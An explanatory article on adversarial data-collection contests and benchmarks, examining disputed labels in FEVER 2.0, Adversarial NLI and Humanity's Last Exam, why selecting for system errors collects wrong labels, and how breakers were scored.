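A more basic problem with δ is that it can miss ambiguous questions and penalize clear ones. The paper's example of an ambiguous question is "What is a capital of Georgia?", whose answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. Skill doesn't help with it, so γ is close to 0 and everyone's predicted chance of answering correctly is close to 50%. The experts' chances then hardly differ, so δ is close to 0 and there is no penalty. The question still gets a score near 0, because the margin between people and models vanishes too. Meanwhile, δ can be large for a clear question that is hard enough to separate good experts from better ones. In the table, the two datasets with the highest κ also have the highest δ. A contest that used AdvScore would do better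 to measure directly whether experts gave the same answer.

Sung and colleagues relied on people rather than the formula to keep bad questions out. In earlier trials, crowd workers had often written ambiguous questions, such as who led the "final siege of Constantinople", so the researchers hired five experienced trivia writers. An editor and the players then removed questions they considered unnatural or ill-posed, leaving 182 of the 399, including the question about the painting.

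AdvScore also needs many human answers. AdvQA used 1,839, about ten per question, and a contest in which each breaker may submit 1,000 inputs could hardly collect answers at that rate. Answer statistics may be more useful for deciding which inputs an expert should look at. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, 2025) used them this way on nine benchmarks. Up to 84% of the questions it flagged were faulty, so even in the best case about one in six was sound, and a breaker would want someone to read the question before rejecting it.

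## Who decides when the correct label is disputed

When the correct label for an input is disputed, a contest needs a rule for who decides. Between 2017 and 2022, different contests let the breakers, the organisers, paid crowd workers or a single expert decide.

### The breaker's own label

In 2017, the organisers scored only against the breakers' own labels, and there were no consequences if a team found that the crowd workers' labels were very different.

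The organisers had already dealt with doubtful sentences in their own training data by dropping the neutral ones. They could have done the same with the breakers' sentences, which might have removed "I think it's a film".

The outside checks that Ettinger and colleagues later proposed could be limited to labels that a builder or another breaker contested. This would save a good deal of time and money, because most pairs would need no check. Each of the six systems broke on between 24% and 29% of the pairs, and they tended to break on the same ones. A builder has little reason to contest a pair that didn't break its system.

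If builders face no penalty for objecting under this scheme, they should object to every break, and the checkers learn nothing from the objections. The scheme also misses wrong labels that happen to match a system's answers, because the builder gains from them and only the breaker who wrote them would gain from correcting them. The remaining errors would therefore make the systems look better than they were.

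### The organisers' ruling

The FEVER 2.0 organisers annotated the claims themselves. Several of them had created the original dataset, so they knew the annotation guidelines well. But their report describes no way for a breaker to appeal, and one team disagreed with them about a whole category of claims.

Kim and Allan looked for sentences in which Wikipedia says that something "is not clear", and wrote claims that stated the unclear thing as fact. One was "In 1899 Arnold Droz-Farny proved Droz-Farny line theorem", about a result in triangle geometry. According to Wikipedia, Droz-Farny stated the theorem in 1899, but "it is not clear whether he had a proof". Kim and Allan labelled the claim "not enough information" and expected systems to answer "supported" or "refuted" instead, because the page discusses the theorem.

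The annotators rejected the team's label for this claim and for 16 of the other 19 claims of this type that they examined. They didn't say which label they preferred. Kim and Allan could not tell whether the annotators had treated the "not clear" sentences as evidence or had found something in other articles.

The argument for the team's label is that a FEVER claim is supported if Wikipedia shows it to be true and refuted if Wikipedia shows it to be false, and here Wikipedia does neither. Droz-Farny may have had a proof that he never published, in which case the claim is true. The FEVER guidelines treated "Shakira is Canadian" the same way.

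The argument for "refuted" depends on what it means to prove a theorem. Mathematicians usually credit a proof to the person who gives one that others can check. Pierre de Fermat wrote in the 17th century that he had a proof of his last theorem, but historians don't say he proved it. On this view, someone who stated a theorem but left no known proof did not prove it in 1899, even if he had a proof in mind. The Wikipedia sentence is then good evidence against the claim.

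If another article credited Droz-Farny with a proof, an annotator who found it could also reasonably have labeled the claim "supported". The correct label would then depend on how long the annotator searched.

The team's label fits the Shakira precedent better, but "refuted" is defensible enough that a builder shouldn't lose points for that answer. A system that answered "supported" is wrong whether the correct label is "refuted" or "not enough information". Unless another article supported the claim, the organisers could have counted it as a break for that system without settling the dispute. Their rules allowed only one correct label per claim, so they counted the whole claim as the breaker's mistake.

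The decision mattered a good deal to the team. Annotators judged that 26 of the 101 claims for which Kim and Allan published results had a wrong label. These included 17 of the 20 claims of this type, but only 9 of the other 81 (11%).

The team had more success with claims that Wikipedia reports and then describes as false. One was that the September Dossier, a British government document, revealed the fact that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. According to Wikipedia, investigators later proved the dossier's allegations false. The team labelled these claims "refuted", and the annotators accepted the label for 6 of 7. So the disagreement was mainly about claims that Wikipedia leaves uncertain. The 17 rejections probably all came from one decision about how to label those claims, and a sentence on this in the contest rules would have prevented most of them.

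### Two verifiers and a third to break ties

In Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues left the decision to other crowd workers rather than to the writer or the organisers. When a model failed to predict the label a writer was aiming for, these workers read the context and the hypothesis and chose a label themselves.

| What the verifiers decide | Result | Where the item goes |
|---|---|---|
| the first two both agree with the writer | label confirmed | training, development or test data |
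| the first two split, and a third agrees with the writer | label confirmed | training, development or test data |
| two verifiers agree on a different label | the verifiers overrule the writer | training data only |
| the verifiers reach no agreement | no label | discarded |

Items that the model got right went into the training data with the writer's label, without verification. As in the 2017 proposal, a wrong label that matches the model's answer never reaches a verifier. This gap matters less here because the development and test sets contain only confirmed breaks.

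About half of the claimed breaks survived this procedure. The examples that verifiers confirmed were also much better training data than the unconfirmed ones. In the later rounds, a model trained on the unconfirmed examples did no better than chance.

The paper's appendix reports how well people agreed. Fleiss' kappa compares the writer's label with those of the first two verifiers.

| Round | Fleiss' kappa | Verifiers' agreement with the writer's label |
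|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 86.1% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 84.6% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 83.9% |

These figures look about as good as those of ordinary datasets. Nie and colleagues report 0.68 for FEVER and 0.70 for SNLI, an older inference dataset whose writers weren't trying to fool a model. But the comparison favors Adversarial NLI, because they calculated its kappa on the development and test sets, after the procedure had removed the items with the worst disagreements.

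The effect of this can be worked out. Every item in those sets has three labels, from the writer and the first two verifiers, and at least two of the three match. Let u be the share of items on which all three match. Any two of the three people agree on all of those items and, on average, on a third of the rest, so their average agreement is

u + (1 − u)/3

The three labels are almost equally common, so the agreement expected by chance is about 1/3. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that is possible above chance:

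κ = (u + (1 − u)/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = u

So kappa here is the share of items on which the first two verifiers both confirmed the label. If 72% of items were unanimous and one of the first two verifiers dissented on the remaining 28%, the verifiers agreed with the writer 72 + 14 = 86% of the time, which matches the published figure in the other column. The other two rounds also match.

So for about three in ten items that the benchmark treats as confirmed, one of the first two verifiers chose a different label. Agreement across all the claimed breaks must have been lower.

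A linguist who tagged 500 development items from each round was far less critical, flagging only 3–4% as ambiguous or having a debatable label. Some of the dissenting verifiers presumably made careless mistakes. But the linguist judged whether an existing label was debatable, while the verifiers had to choose one, and people may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

### Dynabench and the 2022 expert

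Dynabench kept the rule that other people must check an input that fools a model, but the number of checkers varied by task. For the sentiment dataset *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) had five crowd workers label each sentence as positive, negative, neutral or mixed, and a label needed at least three votes. They also published the vote split for each sentence, so later users can separate unanimous labels from those decided 3–2.

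Checking only a sample takes less work. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) describes giving about 20% of the questions in each batch to a separate group of crowd workers, who checked whether the questions were answerable and the answers correct. This shows roughly how many bad questions a dataset contains, but not which of the unchecked 80% are bad. Sampling is adequate for training data but much less so for a contest, where each question affects somebody's score.

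The 2022 DADC task went the other way and had an expert validate the submissions. The steps were:

1. A team submitted 100 questions, and the software decided whether each had fooled the model.
2. The team explained each success, including any that it thought the software had missed.
3. After the submission period, the validator checked the questions against the published instructions.
4. The organisers ranked the teams by validated model error rate, the share of a team's questions that fooled the model and passed the check.

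Under the DADC Workshop's rules, teams could not withdraw a submitted question, so only the validator could correct the two false successes that Romero Diaz and colleagues had submitted by mistake. The team argued that a contest should treat expert writers' answers as the gold standard, subject to validation, and that word overlap was better suited to crowd workers. Their argument is sensible for the "Tinker Tailor" question, where the software was plainly wrong, but it relies heavily on one validator, and the rules mention no second reader or appeal.

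Nobody appears to have published a validated figure to replace the 62% error rate of the winners, Kovatchev and colleagues. The abstract in the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* still describes the result as pending validation. The DADC Workshop (2022) promised on its home page to announce the results on 14 July 2022. The page lists talks by three teams, including the winners, but no scores.

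Validated rates from the year before are much lower. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) reports that crowd workers fooled four models at validated rates between 6.7% and 21.4%. The two models with the best results were fooled 6.7% and 9.2% of the time. The model in the 2022 contest came from this work. Much of the gap between these rates and 62% is probably due to effort and skill. The crowd workers spent under two minutes on each question, while the winners, many of them linguists, spent five to ten minutes on each passage and often worked in groups. But we can't know how much of the gap would have remained after validation.

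### What a vote cannot settle

Suppose that a share q of all competent readers would choose the writer's label. Under the Adversarial NLI procedure, the first two verifiers both confirm it with probability q². They split with probability 2q(1 − q), and the third then confirms it with probability q. The chance that the label passes is

q² + 2q(1 − q) × q = q²(3 − 2q)

| Readers who would choose the writer's label | Chance that it passes |
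|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 30% | 22% |

The procedure works well when nearly everyone agrees. When readers are evenly divided, it is no better than a coin toss. It also often accepts a label that most readers would reject.

A larger panel may not resolve such divisions, because they do not always come from carelessness. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked 50 people to judge each of about 500 sentence pairs from five inference datasets, using a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. If people disagree only through carelessness or imprecision, their answers should cluster around one point. For each pair, the researchers tested whether a statistical model with one cluster or one that allowed several better predicted held-back answers. About 20% of the pairs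 had a substantial second cluster. The disagreement persisted when the researchers collected more answers and when they gave the judges more context.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced the dataset ChaosNLI in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* They took 3,113 items from SNLI and the similar dataset MNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, and had 100 new people label each one. The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These were the most disputed items, so the figures would be much lower for a whole dataset. But a breaking contest also has many disputed items, and its panels usually have fewer than five people.

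They also found that the best models of the time were almost always right on items with high human agreement and barely better than chance on items with low agreement. A breaker who looks for items that models get wrong will therefore find many that people disagree on. A wrong answer on one of these is weak evidence against the system.

Even a unanimous vote can leave the correct label in dispute. One Adversarial NLI passage says that a man called Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing. The hypothesis is "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing." The model answered entailment, but the writer and both verifiers chose contradiction, because "some" normally suggests "not all". In logic, though, anyone who gave all the information also gave some of it, so the model's answer is correct. The three people showed how ordinary readers understand "some", but the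 organisers decide whether the task should follow ordinary usage or logic.

Another confirmed item has a label that is now out of date. The passage describes the film *Toolbox Murders* as a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same name, and the hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old". Both verifiers agreed that this was entailed, which was correct in 2019. In 2026, the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a system that answers "contradiction" today deserves credit.

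Voting is also a poor way to settle facts that the voters don't know. A hundred crowd workers could show how most people read "proved" in the Droz-Farny claim, but not whether Droz-Farny had a proof.

### Asking about the system's answer too

A verifier usually checks the writer's label, not the system's answer. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (Ding, Botzer and Weninger, DADC Workshop 2022) checked both the annotators' labels and the systems' answers in entity linking, where a system matches a name in a text to the right entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia. The usual test counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the annotators' choice. Ding and colleagues instead showed people the links afterwards and asked whether each was correct. The systems did far better on this test than on the usual one, and people accepted their links about as often as the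 annotators' links, or more often.

People who see one plausible answer may accept it without thinking of a better one, so the result depends partly on which answer they see. A contest could reduce this bias by showing the judge the breaker's label and the system's answer in random order, without saying which is which, and asking separately whether each is acceptable. If the judge accepts both, the input is ambiguous and the system should not lose points. If the judge accepts only the breaker's label, the break is valid.

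Verifiers disagreed on three of the twelve published Adversarial NLI examples. In two of these, on melee weapons and on a company's payroll, the model chose entailment and none of the people who labelled the item did, so the model was wrong whichever person was right. The third was about an Indian politician whose brother was a novelist. The hypothesis said that he "has a brother who was a novelist and a politician". The writer and two verifiers chose neutral, because the passage doesn't say that the brother was a politician. The third verifier chose entailment, as the model had. The benchmark counts all three examples as equally good breaks, but the evidence that the model was wrong is weaker in the politician example.

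The same check could justify keeping some items on which the verifiers overruled the writer. If the writer chose entailment, the verifiers chose contradiction and the model answered neutral, the model was wrong under either label. Adversarial NLI kept such items out of its test set.

### Labels that rest on norms

Some labels depend on what people consider acceptable, so a verifier has no independent fact to check. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, had crowd workers write offensive messages that a classifier would mistake for safe ones. Workers had to decide what was offensive by considering whether it would be OK to send the message in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online.

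This question covers much of what a guideline would otherwise have to spell out. A crude joke may be fine between old friends and offensive to a stranger, and the question specifies which situation to judge. It doesn't specify whose sense of politeness to apply, so two panels from different countries or age groups could judge the same message differently without either being wrong.

A majority vote is a more natural way to decide whether a message is offensive to a stranger than to decide the brother's profession. The brother's profession doesn't depend on the verifiers, but their reactions are a large part of what the offensiveness label means. The result applies only to people like the voters, so organisers need to report who they were.

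Expert rulings are harder to justify here, because a linguist has no special authority over what strangers find rude. An expert can still rule if the label records whether a message breaks a written policy, such as a website's ban on threats. That is a question of interpretation, like the one about "not enough information" in FEVER. The 2017 sentiment labels fall in between. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil's question about wanting to see the film depends on taste, and their question about five stars calls for a guess about the reviewer.

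### Four ways to handle a dispute

A contest can discard a disputed item, follow the majority, ask an expert to decide, or keep all the labels people gave. The Droz-Farny claim would have a different outcome under each method.

| Method | What happens to the Droz-Farny claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | nobody gains or loses points | also removes fair tests on difficult wording |
| Majority vote | it gets the label that most of the panel prefers | a small panel may not reflect most readers |
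| Expert ruling | it gets one label, which ideally comes with a reason | everything depends on one person's reading |
| Keep all the labels | "supported" is wrong if few or no readers choose it | needs many readers for each item |

Discarding a disputed input is the safest choice when its only purpose is to make a system fail, since the breaker can write another. It is a worse choice if the contest is meant to show how systems handle vague or hedged language, because those are the inputs people dispute. FEVER 2.0 was harsher and also lowered the breaker's score when a claim was rejected. That is reasonable for a careless label, but the Droz-Farny label was carefully considered.

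An expert is the best judge of disputes about facts and written rules. The expert should give reasons so the next breaker can follow the ruling. Kim and Allan, for example, had to guess why the annotators rejected their 17 claims.

Keeping all the labels suits items on which competent readers differ. Shared tasks on this approach have attracted a good deal of interest. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third edition of one for systems trained on data with many disagreements. More than 130 groups registered for the previous edition, and 30 submitted predictions. That edition scored systems partly by cross-entropy, which compares the probabilities a system gives to the labels with the shares of people who chose them:

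−Σ p(label) × ln q(label)

Here p is the share of people who chose a label, q is the system's probability for it, and a lower score is better. Suppose 60% of readers choose neutral and 40% choose entailment. A system that gives these labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.67, while one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 scores 1.85. Ordinary accuracy would rate the two systems equally, since both give neutral the higher probability. A contest could use this measure to penalise a system for being too sure about a disputed item, without assuming that the item has one right answer.

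Roth and Schlechtweg (2025) organised a workshop whose shared task had separate subtasks for the typical judgment, measured as the median of the annotators' ratings, and the amount of disagreement, measured as the average difference between pairs of annotators. For example, ratings of 4, 4 and 4 and ratings of 1, 4 and 4 both have a median of 4, but the average difference is 0 for the first set and 2 for the second. A breaking contest could calculate both numbers and send only the items with large differences to an expert.

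The amount of disagreement doesn't show whether a dissenter has a good reason, so *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) collected annotators' reasons. Annotators labelled 500 inference items and explained each label. They then judged whether each explanation was a valid reason for its label, making 7,732 judgments of 1,933 explanations. A label that nobody can justify is probably a mistake, but an item is ambiguous if two different labels for it have valid reasons. The LeWiDi organisers used this dataset for the inference part of their 2025 task.

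The method would probably have separated the cases above. The verifier who thought the novelist was also a politician would have struggled to find support in the passage. An annotator who labelled the Droz-Farny claim "refuted" could have explained that a proof has to be public, and other annotators might well have accepted that. The method also costs less than collecting 100 votes, because a few people's reasons are often enough to show that two labels are defensible.

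The evidence so far supports using language models to choose which items people should read, but not to make the final decision. In the VariErr study, GPT-4 was the best automatic method for telling mistakes from legitimate differences, but it was less accurate than people. Truong's statistical method and the automatic judges in *Decodability Is Not Validity* flagged sound items along with faulty ones.

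A breaking contest is an unusually hard place to use a model as the judge, even though newer models are much stronger than GPT-4. Breakers look for inputs that language models misread, and a judge built in a similar way to the target may misread them too. Such a judge would mark many of the system's wrong answers as correct. In the example about Greg, a model judge that interpreted "some" as the attacked model did would have overruled a label that three people had agreed on.

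## Why selecting for system errors collects wrong labels

When a writer and a system disagree about a sentence, the cause may be a real weakness in the system or a wrong label from the writer. A contest that collects these disagreements therefore also collects writers' mistakes, which usually make up a larger share of the collected sentences than of all the sentences people wrote.

### The two-label case

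Suppose breakers submit 2,000 film-review sentences, each labelled positive or negative, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Suppose also that the system's mistakes are independent of the writers' mistakes. The table breaks down the sentences for a weak system, which misjudges 30% of them, and a strong system, which misjudges 5%.

| Writer's label | System's answer | Claimed break? | Weak system | Strong system |
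|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | no | 1,330 | 1,805 |
| right | wrong | yes, valid | 570 | 95 |
| wrong | right | yes, invalid | 70 | 95 |
| wrong | wrong | no | 30 | 5 |

The weak system produces 640 claimed breaks, of which 70 (11%) are invalid. The strong system produces 190, of which 95 (50%) are invalid. The writers were equally careful in both cases. Their mistakes make up a larger share of the strong system's claimed breaks mainly because that system made far fewer errors.

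In general, let e be the share of wrong labels and m the share of items on which the system errs. A wrong label leads to a claimed break when the system is right, which happens on e(1 − m) of the items. A right label leads to one when the system is wrong, which happens on (1 − e)m. The invalid share of claimed breaks is therefore

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)m]

| System's error rate | Invalid share if 5% of labels are wrong | Invalid share if 1% are wrong |
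|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 2% |
| 10% | 32% | 8% |
| 5% | 50% | 16% |
| 1% | 84% | 50% |

When the system and the writers make mistakes equally often, half of the claimed breaks are invalid, however often that is. Once the system makes fewer mistakes than the writers, most of the claimed breaks are the writers' mistakes, so checking becomes more necessary as systems improve. The 2017 organisers could skip checking without too much harm because each of their systems broke on roughly a quarter of the pairs. Skipping it would ruin a contest against a system that is nearly always right. Grading mistakes, described earlier, add more false breaks.

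Letting writers try again produces more false breaks. Suppose a writer gets up to ten attempts at a passage and stops at the first apparent success, and the system and the writer's label are each wrong 5% of the time. The chance of a claimed break is then 9.5% per attempt and about 63% over ten attempts. Half of those claims are invalid, so nearly a third of the passages end in a false break.

The formula changes slightly when answers are open, as in most question answering. A wrong label and a wrong system answer always match when there are only two labels, so the last row of the first table produces no claimed breaks, but they usually differ when answers are open, and the item then becomes a claimed break. The share of claimed breaks with a wrong label is then about e / [e + (1 − e)m]. For 5% wrong labels, that is 15% against the weak system and 51% against the strong one.

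### Where independence fails

Writers and systems often have trouble with the same sentences. Let b be the share of items on which both are wrong. In the two-label case the invalid share becomes

(e − b) / (e + m − 2b)

The mistakes are independent when b = em. More overlap than that lowers the invalid share of claimed breaks if the system errs more often than the writers, and raises it if the writers err more often. With 5% wrong labels and a 30% system error rate, the invalid share falls from 11% under independence to about 4% if both are wrong on 4% of items, because most of the wrong labels then match the system's answer and nobody claims a break. If the system errs on only 1% of items and the writers mislabelled all of those items too, every claimed break is invalid.

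Writers probably mislabel more often in a contest than in an ordinary dataset, because people who are trying to fool a system write sentences near the boundary between two labels, where their own labels are least reliable. A writer who has just seen the system's answer may also settle on a reading that makes that answer wrong. Adversarial NLI reduced this risk by assigning the target label in advance, but after eight failed attempts a worker could still decide that a vague sentence fitted the target well enough.

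The formula also assumes that every item has one right label, which ambiguous sentences lack.

### Adversarial NLI before and after checking

Nie and colleagues reported how often the model disagreed with the writer in each round, and how often it still counted as wrong after at least two other people had confirmed the label. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Round | Model errors before checking | Model errors after checking | Claimed breaks not confirmed |
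|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 38% |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 51% |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 51% |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 53% |

The first round used Wikipedia passages and a weaker model. The second used similar passages and a stronger model trained on the first round's data. The third added news, fiction, court transcripts and other kinds of text, so its Wikipedia passages make the fairest comparison with the earlier rounds. On Wikipedia passages, the confirmed error rate fell each round and the unconfirmed share of claims rose, as the formula predicts.

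But wrong labels explain only part of the difference between the two error rates. Some of the rejected items were ambiguous, and verifiers will have rejected others through carelessness. If wrong labels explained the whole difference, the two-label formula would imply that the first round's writers mislabelled about one example in seven, which seems too many for people who had a passage and a target label to work from.

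The difference also shrank from 11.35 percentage points in the first round to 7.87 on the third round's Wikipedia passages. If the rate of wrong labels had been constant and mistakes independent, the difference should have grown slightly, because a better model agrees with fewer of the wrong labels. The writers may have become more careful, since pay rose in later rounds and they earned a bonus for confirmed breaks. The stronger models may also have handled some ambiguous sentences as most readers would.

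Checking removed most but not all of the wrong labels. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later had an expert in linguistics read all 3,200 items in the development set, which contained only confirmed breaks. The expert disagreed with the label on 3.3% of items in the first round, 2.5% in the second and 2.2% in the third, or about one in 38 overall. For example, one passage explained how to limbo with a long pole, but the confirmed label for "limbo is a type of dance" was neutral. The expert tagged ambiguous items separately.

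### Humanity's Last Exam

Some current exams for language models select for system errors on purpose. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from questions submitted by specialists around the world, contains 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other fields. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that each question was tested on several leading models before any expert reviewed it. All of the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since a model might guess.

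Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. Reviewers had up to five minutes to check each answer. That is enough time to see whether a question is clear and suits the exam, but often not enough to solve a problem that every model had failed.

Even if contributors rarely made mistakes, the first stage could have collected many wrong answers. Suppose that contributors attached a wrong answer to 3% of the 70,000 attempts, and that no model gave the same wrong answer. All 2,100 of those attempts would have passed the models' test, making up about 16% of the 13,000 that passed. This is only an illustration, because contributors could try versions of the same question and the reviewers rejected most of the 13,000.

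One question concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target should accept the draft's words if the same model plays both roles. The exam's answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers for the two roles. The method's acceptance rule, however, is

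r = min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give to a word. If the models are identical, the ratio is 1 and so is r. An engineer could defend the original answer as a description of real hardware, but a model that reasoned correctly from the algorithm would have counted as wrong. If all the models had done so, the question would have passed the entry test because of its faulty answer.

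#### How many answers were wrong

Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, were the first to estimate its error rate. They ran two audits of 300 questions and found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, examined the chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis. It found that about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading, judging by published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It then released a smaller, vetted set. In their reply, Phan and colleagues put the figure at 18%, or 25% with a single reviewer.

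These estimates conflict less than they seem to. The 15.4% covers all subjects, while the others cover fields where findings often depend on experimental conditions. The two sides also applied different standards. An answer can conflict with a published paper and still be right, and a single reviewer can be mistaken. Even the lowest estimate is about six times the label error rate that the expert found among the confirmed items of Adversarial NLI.

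In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists first judged each question and its answer, leading models each attempted it eight times, and internal experts then decided whether to accept it. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent expert teams proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose between or combined them. They repaired 1,143 questions and marked the other 689 as uncertain.

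Not all of the 1,143 repairs corrected wrong answers. Some changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores, and others fixed garbled notation in the question. The published scores allow an estimate of how many questions had their text or answer changed. After the corrections, GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on those questions and 9.95 points over all the questions without images. If only the changed questions contributed to that overall gain, they made up 9.95 ÷ 38.04 = 26% of the questions without images. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models with published scores.

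The next table gives five models' scores in percent. The last column estimates each model's score on the unchanged questions, using the 26% figure.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 46 |
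| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 24 |

The ranking over all the questions stayed the same after the corrections, so the faulty questions did not matter to anyone who only wanted to know which model was best. But the corrected questions were easier than the rest, and much easier for the two weakest models in the table. The selection effect would produce this pattern, since every model can fail an easy question if its labeled answer is wrong.

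Other explanations are possible. The unchanged questions include the uncertain ones, some of which may have wrong answers that lower every model's score. The checkers also used models' answers as evidence, which could have biased some corrections towards the answers models tend to give, although the experts made the final decisions. Several of the researchers work for the team that makes the Qwen models, which were among those tested.

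The corrections also made the models look less overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Before the corrections, it had often been confident in answers that were marked wrong. Organisers with little time could therefore start by checking the questions where a system confidently contradicts the given answer.

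#### The same exam with stronger models

When the exam came out in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. If 15.4% of the exam's answers are wrong and a model matches none of them, those questions account for about 17% of the first model's recorded errors (15.4 ÷ 92) and about 60% of the second's (15.4 ÷ 25.8). These are upper limits, since a model can match a wrong answer by making the same mistake or by having seen the answer online. Even so, many of the best models' recorded failures on the original exam are probably mistakes in the exam itself.

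The exam's makers removed questions that models could answer by searching the web. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, says on its leaderboard page that some were replaced from a backup pool. Removing them made the exam a better test of reasoning but may also have raised the share of wrong answers in its answer key. If a search turns up the expected answer, somebody else has published it, so the removed questions probably had better-supported answers than the ones that stayed.

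Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version meant for continued updates. In 2026 the makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists HLE-Diamond in the firm's current index and the original exam among its legacy tests. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, published in October 2026, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond.

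### Checking items the system got right

Checking only the claimed breaks misses wrong labels that match the system's answers. The weak system in the example has a true error rate of 30%. Without checking, the measured rate would be 32%, or 640 errors out of 2,000. Correcting the labels of the claimed breaks would lower it to 28.5%, or 570 errors. The remaining difference from the true rate is small, but it grows if the system and the writers tend to misread the same sentences.

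The remedy is to check a random sample of the items on which the system and the writer agreed. This also tests the independence assumption. If the sample contains many more wrong labels than the formula predicts, the writers and the system probably share some mistakes, and the system's score is too high.

Most of this work confirms correct labels. With the strong system in the example, 5 of the 1,810 agreed items have wrong labels, or about one in 360, compared with half of the claimed breaks. If a verifier checks a sample of 300 agreed items and finds no errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the agreed items have wrong labels. Checking this sample as well as the 190 claimed breaks takes about two and a half times as much work as checking the claimed breaks alone, but still far less than reading all 2,000 items.

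The time needed per item depends on the material. Williams and colleagues' expert spent several hundred hours on 3,200 short passages, or roughly five minutes each, though much of that time went into tagging the kinds of reasoning involved. At that rate, one reader needs about 25 hours for 300 items. The five-minute reviews for Humanity's Last Exam suggest that specialist questions take much longer.

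*AtomCite* (2026) audits data for checking whether cited pages support the claims made about them. Two annotators, working blind, read every item where any system disagreed with the existing label. The label was wrong in 72.9% of cases where the paper's own method disagreed with it, but in only 2.3% of cases where only two less accurate methods did. The annotators also read 50 items that nobody disputed and found no errors, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to 7.3%.

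Organisers can learn more from a sample by drawing more heavily from the groups where they expect errors and then correcting for the uneven sampling. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of a test in which AI agents reproduce known software flaws. Language models labelled each task in two rounds, and the labels matched for 1,400 tasks. The researchers then reviewed 90 of those without seeing the labels and found two errors, both among the 25 tasks sampled from a group of 149. Two in 25 is 8%, or about 12 tasks in that group, so the estimated error rate for all 1,400 is 0.85%. Ignoring the uneven sampling would have given 2.2%. The researchers warned that groups with no observed errors could still contain some.

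A contest should also mix the agreed items in with the claimed breaks before giving them to verifiers. A verifier who knows that every item fooled a system may look for reasons to side with the system or the writer. With a mixed list, the verifier has to judge each item from the sentence alone.

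## How breakers and builders were scored

The 2017 and 2019 contests used different formulas to turn accepted breaks into points. Both sets had flaws that affect how much the published rankings mean.

### The 2017 breaker score

Ettinger and colleagues scored each breaker j against N systems with the formula

score(j) = (1/N) Σ acc(i) × break(i, j) / |D_j|

Here |D_j| is the number of pairs the breaker submitted, break(i, j) is the number of those pairs that broke system i, and acc(i) is system i's accuracy on the development data. The organisers multiplied by accuracy so that a break against a strong system would count for more than one against a weak system.

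Suppose two systems have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, and a breaker's 100 pairs break the first 30 times and the second 50 times. The first system contributes 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 and the second 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30, and the score is their average, 0.285. Each break against the stronger system counts 1.5 times as much, but the weaker one contributes more because it broke more often. The highest possible score here is 0.75, the average accuracy of the two systems, so scores from contests with different systems aren't comparable.

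The accuracy weight does little to correct for guessing. A system that picked one of the two labels at random would have an accuracy of 0.5 and would get exactly one sentence right in about half of all pairs, whatever the edits were. It would therefore add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to every breaker's score, almost as much as the strong system adds for 30 breaks.

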